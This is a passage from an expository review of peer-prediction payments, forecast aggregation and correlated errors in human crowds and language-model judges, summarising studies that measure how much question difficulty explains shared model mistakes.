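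The guarantee covers only judges who use the same strategy on every question. Mandal and colleagues note that this restriction is harmless when questions are alike but may not be when they differ, and leave the other strategies to future work. Answering by type is one of them. On questions where "yes" is usually correct, honest judges both say "yes" 58% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and this is the only pair of answers that earns a point. Judges who answer by type always give it. The table shows the average pay under each rule:

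| Rule | Both judges honest | One honest, one answering by type | Both answering by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, with deductions from any question | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Agreement, with deductions from the same type | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Mechanism for different types | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

Mandal and colleagues tested their mechanism on data from a popular map platform, whose users answer yes-or-no questions about places. The data covered about 20,885 combinations of region, kind of business and question. For each combination, they treated the observed frequencies of pairs of answers as the true probabilities and calculated what judges would earn by answering honestly, always saying "yes", always saying "no" or answering at random.

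Under their mechanism, honesty paid more than each of the three alternatives in all 204 pairings of region and business, whatever share of the other users was dishonest. Two earlier mechanisms, which score each question separately, sometimes paid more for random answers than for honest ones. Honest answers to factual questions, such as whether a café has free wireless internet, tended to earn more than answers to subjective ones, such as whether a restaurant is noisy.

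All three alternatives ignore the question, so the test did not include answering by type. It also simulated strategies rather than observing people respond to payments, so it cannot show whether people would find a more profitable one.

### Hidden differences in difficulty

Differences in difficulty also affect pay when judges cannot see them, although judges then have no visible type to coordinate on and always saying "yes" still earns nothing. If the correct answer is "yes" as often as "no", the expected pay from agreement beyond chance is half the average product of the two judges' edges (2p(q) − 1 for each).

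In the running example, honest judges agree on 66% of the shared questions and earn 0.16. If accuracy were 0.7 on every question, they would agree on 58% and earn 0.08. Varying difficulty doubles the pay without making judges more accurate on average. For the same reason, agreement leads to overestimates of accuracy when there is no answer key. An organizer who assumes uniform difficulty when setting payments will spend twice as much as planned, but honest judges still earn more than those who don't look at the questions.

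The doubled pay all comes from the easy questions, where honest judges earn 0.32, since they earn nothing on the hard ones. A judge who works out the correct answer to a hard question earns nothing extra if the others guess, because any answer agrees with a guess half the time. Paying for agreement therefore gives judges little incentive to become experts on questions that others cannot answer.

Misleading questions cause a worse problem when a judge can recognize them. Suppose 70% of the other judges choose the same wrong answer. A judge who knows the correct answer earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for reporting it and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for repeating the common mistake. The proofs that these payments encourage honesty exclude this situation because they assume that a judge knows nothing about a question beyond the answer they are supposed to report.

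Judges may also find different questions hard. The historian and the chemist from the earlier example agree on only half the questions, so comparing their answers earns them nothing.

To account for differences between judges, Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, group judges by how they answer and learn how each group's answers correspond to the other groups' answers. If one group of graders uses only A and E, for instance, an A from that group might count as agreeing with a B from an accurate grader. But the method assumes that the questions are alike before anyone answers them. If historians and chemists answer a mixture of history and chemistry questions, the organizer would still have to separate the subjects to find any correlation.

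### Using peer scores as weights

Rules that pay judges for agreement can also identify the good judges after everyone has answered. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used five peer-prediction mechanisms to score forecasters who stated the probability of an event. Three reward correlation with another forecaster, including correlated agreement and the determinant mechanism in Frongillo's example. The other two construct a substitute for the outcome from the crowd's forecasts and score each forecast against it.

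The method ranks all forecasters by one of these scores. For each event, it takes the top 10% of forecasters or the top ten, whichever is more, and averages their forecasts with equal weights.

Wang and colleagues prove that the scores rank forecasters correctly in the limit of many events, under conditions that vary somewhat by score. They generally assume that events are alike beforehand and that forecasts are independent given the outcome. Varying difficulty violates one of these assumptions. If each event's difficulty is fixed, the events are not alike, and if difficulty is drawn at random with each event, forecasts are correlated given the outcome.

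The ranking is more robust than the payments, though. Nobody had paid these forecasters according to their peer scores, so they had no reason to manipulate the scores. Shared difficulty alone need not change the ranking either. Under the logistic formula, on every question that isn't pure guessing, a more able judge agrees with any better-than-chance judge more often than a less able judge does. With balanced answers, the more able judge therefore gets the higher correlation score.

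The 14 datasets contained between 50 and 122 yes-or-no questions each. Four came from the Good Judgment Project and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, both long-running forecasting tournaments. The other seven were those that Prelec, Seung and McCoy had used to test the surprisingly popular rule. Wang and colleagues measured errors with a doubled Brier score, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The table shows the average error in each group of datasets, with the range across the five ways of scoring forecasters:

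| Data | Average of all forecasts | Average of top-ranked forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 datasets) | 0.161 | 0.082–0.088 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | 0.180 | 0.158–0.175 |
| State capitals (3) | 0.382 | 0.189–0.225 |
| General knowledge (1) | 0.480 | 0.434–0.474 |
| Skin lesions (1) | 0.441 | 0.429–0.451 |
| Prices of artworks (2) | 0.403 | 0.407–0.413 |
| All 14 datasets | 0.290 | 0.221–0.230 |

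Selecting forecasters gave significantly lower errors than the simple average on eight to ten datasets, depending on the score, and significantly higher errors on one. The choice of score made little difference. About half of the forecasters in the top 30% were the same under all five scores, and about 60% of those were among the true top 30%.

The gains were largest in the Good Judgment Project and on state capitals. On the capitals, many people made the same mistakes, but those who knew some capitals probably knew others too, so agreement across all 50 questions could identify them. For the artworks, selecting judges did not help, and in one of the two groups it raised the error from 0.473 to more than 0.52, worse than always answering 50%. A score based on agreement may favor people who share the common assumption that expensive works are rare. These groups also had only 20 judges each,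 so the "top ten" were half the crowd.

Wang and colleagues also tested a statistical model that infers the outcomes from everyone's forecasts without an answer key. It was almost perfect on two of the three state-capital datasets, with errors of 0.000 and 0.037, but its error on general knowledge was 0.841. The model tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so its error is very large when it is wrong. Averaging selected forecasters gave less extreme probabilities and never had an error that large.

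## How much of the observed correlation difficulty explains

Several of the earlier rules depend on why judges make correlated errors. Ability weights, for example, select the most probable answer if errors are correlated only because some questions are harder for everyone, but they can fail if some judges share mistakes that others do not make. An organizer who measures a correlation therefore needs to know how much of it comes from difficulty, but cannot determine this from the votes alone.

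### Why votes do not reveal the cause

De Finetti's theorem shows that the answers of an unlimited supply of interchangeable judges always look as if each question had a hidden accuracy and every judge answered independently with that accuracy. The error correlation is then the variance of the hidden accuracy divided by x(1 − x), exactly as for difficulty. A hidden variable can therefore explain any positive correlation among such judges, but the theorem doesn't identify the variable.

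Suppose all the judges in the running example learned from the same textbook, which covers only half of the topics. They are right 90% of the time on those topics and guess on the rest. Their votes look the same as those of judges who face a mixture of easy questions and questions that are hard for everyone. But if the textbook causes the pattern, readers of another book might find the opposite half easy. A large crowd with equal numbers of readers of each book would then cast about 70% of its votes for the correct answer to every question, and its majority would almost always be right. If the hard questions were hard for everyone, no crowd's majority could be right more than 75% of the time.

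Real judges are limited in number and differ in ability. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, prove that for them too, whatever the joint distribution of their right and wrong answers, there is a hidden variable that makes their results independent once it is fixed. The proof uses the complete pattern of right and wrong answers as this variable. Fixing the pattern makes every judge's result certain, and certain events are independent. Nobody would call this variable difficulty, but there are many models between it and a single difficulty value per question, and each more flexible model attributes more of the correlation to something other than shared mistakes.

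Jo and colleagues tested how accounting for question difficulty changes the correlation between language models' errors. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice exam questions, one with 72 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 451 models and 11,994 questions. They estimated each model's chance of answering each question correctly, subtracted it from the actual result, and measured how strongly the differences were correlated between models. When the estimates depended only on each model's ability, the remaining correlations were mostly positive and often strong. When the estimates also accounted for each question's difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. With up to 64 separate abilities per model, they approached zero.

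This could mean that the models share few mistakes beyond what difficulty explains. But Jo and colleagues had estimated difficulty from the same models' answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes a question look hard. To test this, they repeated the analysis using only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common. Almost no correlation remained, and the procedure rated many questions as extremely easy or extremely hard. As they added models from other developers, the correlation between the OpenAI models reappeared. Similarly, when 40 random forests (models built from decision trees) predicted people's incomes, their errors seemed unrelated until the analysis included other types of model.

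Difficulty estimated in this way is specific to one group of judges. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) makes the same objection to methods that infer a question's difficulty from the errors of a single language model. For evidence beyond these estimates, researchers can measure difficulty without using the judges' votes, ask the same judge the same question many times, or check whether judges who are wrong give the same wrong answer.

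### Measuring difficulty by human disagreement

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, collected votes from language models on questions that 100 people had already answered. Kohli treated the people's most common answer as correct and used their disagreement to measure difficulty. The questions came from three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli drew 1,000 questions from each dataset, with equal shares of low, medium and high disagreement.

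The nine judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024 or 2025. On MNLI their average accuracy was 67.5%, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one question.

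Kohli then estimated how accurate the majority would be if the models erred independently on questions of similar difficulty. He sorted the questions into three groups by human disagreement and measured how often each model gave each answer within each group. He then simulated 10,000 votes per question, with each model answering independently at these frequencies. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one.

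Difficulty explained only 6.8%, or about a point and a half, of this 22-point gap. Sorting the questions into ten groups instead of three raised the share to 13.5%. Between 66% and 87% of the gap remained unexplained, depending on the dataset. In another test, Kohli randomly reassigned each model's errors among the questions in the same group, which preserves the effect of difficulty as measured but breaks any other link between the models. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

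Better ways of combining the votes did not help much either. The table includes a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which the models chose the better of two responses. All the rows below the second give percentages of correct answers:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
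| Majority of the nine models | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by known accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single model | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent models | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid–Skene closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI. The accuracy weights closed less than 1% of the gap on MNLI, even though Kohli calculated them from part of the answer key. A method that chose weights to cancel correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI. The best single model beat the majority on three of the four datasets and practically tied on the fourth, but an organizer would need an answer key to find that model.

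Rewording the prompts, reversing the order of the answers and raising the temperature left the effective number of votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94.

### What human disagreement can miss

Kohli's percentages measure how much of the gap is due to difficulty for people, as measured by how much they disagree. An imperfect measure of difficulty can make the effect of difficulty look small. In the running example, difficulty is the only cause of the correlation, and a majority of nine judges is right 75% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. If someone labels every question as easy or hard and 70% of the labels are correct, the judges' average accuracy is 78% on the questions labeled easy and 62% on those labeled hard. A majority of independent judges with these accuracies would be right 87% of the time.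 Kohli's method would therefore attribute only about a fifth of the gap to difficulty, although difficulty causes all of it.

The models' correlation on MNLI is what we would expect if their accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. The differences between Kohli's three groups correspond to about 11 points. The remaining variation could come from differences within the groups, or from questions that are hard for language models but not for people. Human disagreement also can't be used to identify questions that mislead people, because the most common human answer counts as correct by definition.

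There is evidence that models and people find different questions hard. At least 80% of the people agreed on 179 of the MNLI questions. If human disagreement captured what makes questions hard for models, the models' errors should have been nearly independent on these questions. But the models together were worth only 2.7 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30 between their errors.

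Kohli also estimated the effective number of votes in groups of ten people by drawing their answers at random from the 100 recorded for each question. The estimates ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across datasets, which corresponds to error correlations between 0.08 and 0.17. Answers drawn this way are independent given the question, so difficulty accounts for the entire human correlation. These correlations are close to the 0.12 estimated earlier for the Hokkaido students. The models' correlations on the same questions were two to five times as high.

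The correlations also suggest that the models don't simply share one scale of difficulty. If difficulty affected every model alike, pairs of similarly accurate models would have similar correlations. All nine models had accuracies between 64% and 72%, yet the correlation between pairs ranged from 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Having the same developer explains little of this variation, since the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers.

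Kohli's design therefore separates difficulty for people from everything else the models share, but within that remainder it cannot distinguish questions that are inherently hard for language models from mistakes these nine models happen to have in common. The distinction matters less for an organizer who can only choose among such models, because the majority is wrong on the same questions in either case.

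### Asking the same judge many times

A single answer from a judge is either right or wrong, so it gives little information about p_i(q). Researchers can estimate p_i(q) directly from many independent answers by the same judge. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) did this with Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants drank at a conference. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 of these questions, or about 350 answers per model and question. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and eleven had fewer than 15 billion.

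Fortuna and Bertalanič measured each error on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average. The deviations of two answers from one model to the same question were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and +0.03, as independence given the question requires.

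The prompt also has to be the same. For some models, some of the answers came from an older version of the prompt, and all members of a team received the same version. When Fortuna and Bertalanič ignored this, the correlation between deviations rose to as much as 0.65 for one model. The prompt version was a common cause that made independent answers look dependent, as the weather does in the sunny courtroom example.

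Across all questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been just as scattered but centered on the truth, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

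These correlations measure something different from the correlations for right and wrong answers. On a question that is merely hard, estimates would scatter widely on both sides of the truth, and two judges' errors would be unrelated. A correlation of 0.59 means that different models tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. These questions are therefore closer to misleading multiple-choice questions than to hard ones.

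All fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as though their estimates were pulled toward roughly a million. This tendency explained about 17% of the variation in a typical model's average errors. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed its effect, the average errors of different models still had correlations between 0.60 and 0.69.

Comparing the two kinds of correlation separates what is specific to one model from what several models share. The drop from 0.91 to 0.59 is due to peculiarities of individual models. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's other study, on multiple-choice and mathematics questions, the figures were 0.78 and 0.54. The shared part could come from the question, similar training data or a wrong answer key, and Fortuna and Bertalanič state that the correlations "do not identify the cause". They checked the key and flagged 5.5% of its entries as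 possible errors. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error by about 5%, so a faulty key is not the main source.

Repeated answers also show that discussion removed little of the shared error. After the models had read one another's answers and revised their own twice, disagreement within teams of five had fallen by 93%, but the variation in average error between questions had barely changed. Combining five models of similar accuracy lowered the error by 6.6% compared with their separate teams, but none of 4,928 combinations was significantly better than the most accurate model alone. The study tested fairly small models that had to answer briefly, with any extended reasoning mode turned off, and did not include the strongest commercial models.

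Asking the same question repeatedly is less useful with human judges, because people remember their previous answers. Researchers can instead compare separate groups of people, as the Hokkaido experiments did.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

If judges guess at random on hard questions, their wrong answers should be spread evenly across the wrong options. On a question with four options, two judges who are both wrong would then choose the same option a third of the time. If they agree more often than that, something is drawing them toward a particular mistake.

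*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports much more agreement than that, using the same two leaderboards as Jo and colleagues but slightly different sets of models. On the leaderboard with four options per question, when two of the 71 models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On the other, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42% for 349 models, compared with 13% for random choices. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of weaker ones, even when the models came from different developers.

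Newer models also agreed often in a test on Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to fifteen models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5.2. The models' accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best model alone, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

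The chance level for the 87% depends on how the figure was calculated. If it is the agreement between pairs of failing models, chance would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is 100% by definition whenever only one model fails, and would average 67% when two models guess among the wrong options. The fifteen models had an average accuracy of 74.6%, and the majority vote scored almost ten points higher. The vote fell short of the best model partly because it gave the weakest models equal votes.

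The questions that nearly all the models failed show that shared failures can have many causes. Among the ten hardest, two asked about a government resolution whose text the models did not receive, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. Two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, which models tend to avoid in favor of more concrete options. One had an option that mistakenly read "thirty percent (10%)". A lawyer with the right documents would find some of these questions easy, but anyone would have trouble with the faulty one.

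Similar causes appear when four models from different developers are unanimously wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), this happened on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. On closer inspection, two of the six were not genuine shared errors. In one of the others, all four models gave the energy of a chemical reaction per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. That error came from a shared habit of following the same convention rather than a gap in the models' knowledge.

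Models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing any belief about the question. If two models tend to choose the third option when they are unsure, they will often match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controls for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves its preference for certain positions. GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude family still matched more often than their shuffled answers did, but with only 12 shared errors to compare, the difference was not statistically significant.

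Agreement on a wrong option rules out pure guessing, but it doesn't show whether the option would tempt everyone or only judges with similar training. In their analysis of the leaderboards, Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate question with its own difficulty. An option that tempts most models then counts as difficult, so the models' agreement on it is no longer surprising.

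On the 51 MNLI questions that all of Kohli's models got wrong, an average of 35% of people also gave the wrong answer that the models favored, so these questions were partly misleading or ambiguous for people too. But on 26 of the 51, the models wrongly answered "contradiction," which was the correct answer to only about a sixth of all the questions. This looks more like a tendency the models share than a feature of individual questions.

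### Variation between questions in human crowds

Accuracy varies widely between questions for people as well as for language models. The 1,000-question experiment by Simoiu and colleagues included 600 multiple-choice questions, and more than 100 people answered each of them without seeing anyone else's answers. The most popular answer was right on 72% of these questions. The researchers' ranking of the crowd among its members implies that a typical person was right about 52% of the time. If accuracy had been 52% on every question and wrong answers had spread evenly over three or more wrong options, a crowd of 100 would almost never have been wrong. The crowd was wrong on about 170 questions, and chance can account for only a few of these errors.

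The crowd's rank also varied widely between questions on the same topic. On some questions it did better than 95% of individuals, and on others it did worse than the typical individual, although Simoiu and colleagues note that the very low ranks partly reflect how they handled ties. How much the rank varied depends on which questions were selected. Students picked 20 at random for each topic, and the researchers avoided topics on which they expected everyone or no one to know the answers. The participants were all English speakers in the United States, recruited on one online platform. Each person answered a question once, so the data show that the participants failed together but not whether other people would fail on the same questions.

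The experiment did isolate one cause of correlation, which was seeing other people's answers. Simoiu and colleagues randomly assigned some people to see the crowd's most popular answers so far before giving their own. Every condition used the same questions, so difficulty cannot explain any difference between them. Seeing the popular answers lowered the crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72% to 67%. The first three people to answer each question saw no earlier answers, and if they happened to do badly, the crowd did not recover. Crowds whose members saw only the three most recent answers did recover, and were right as often as crowds whose members answered alone.
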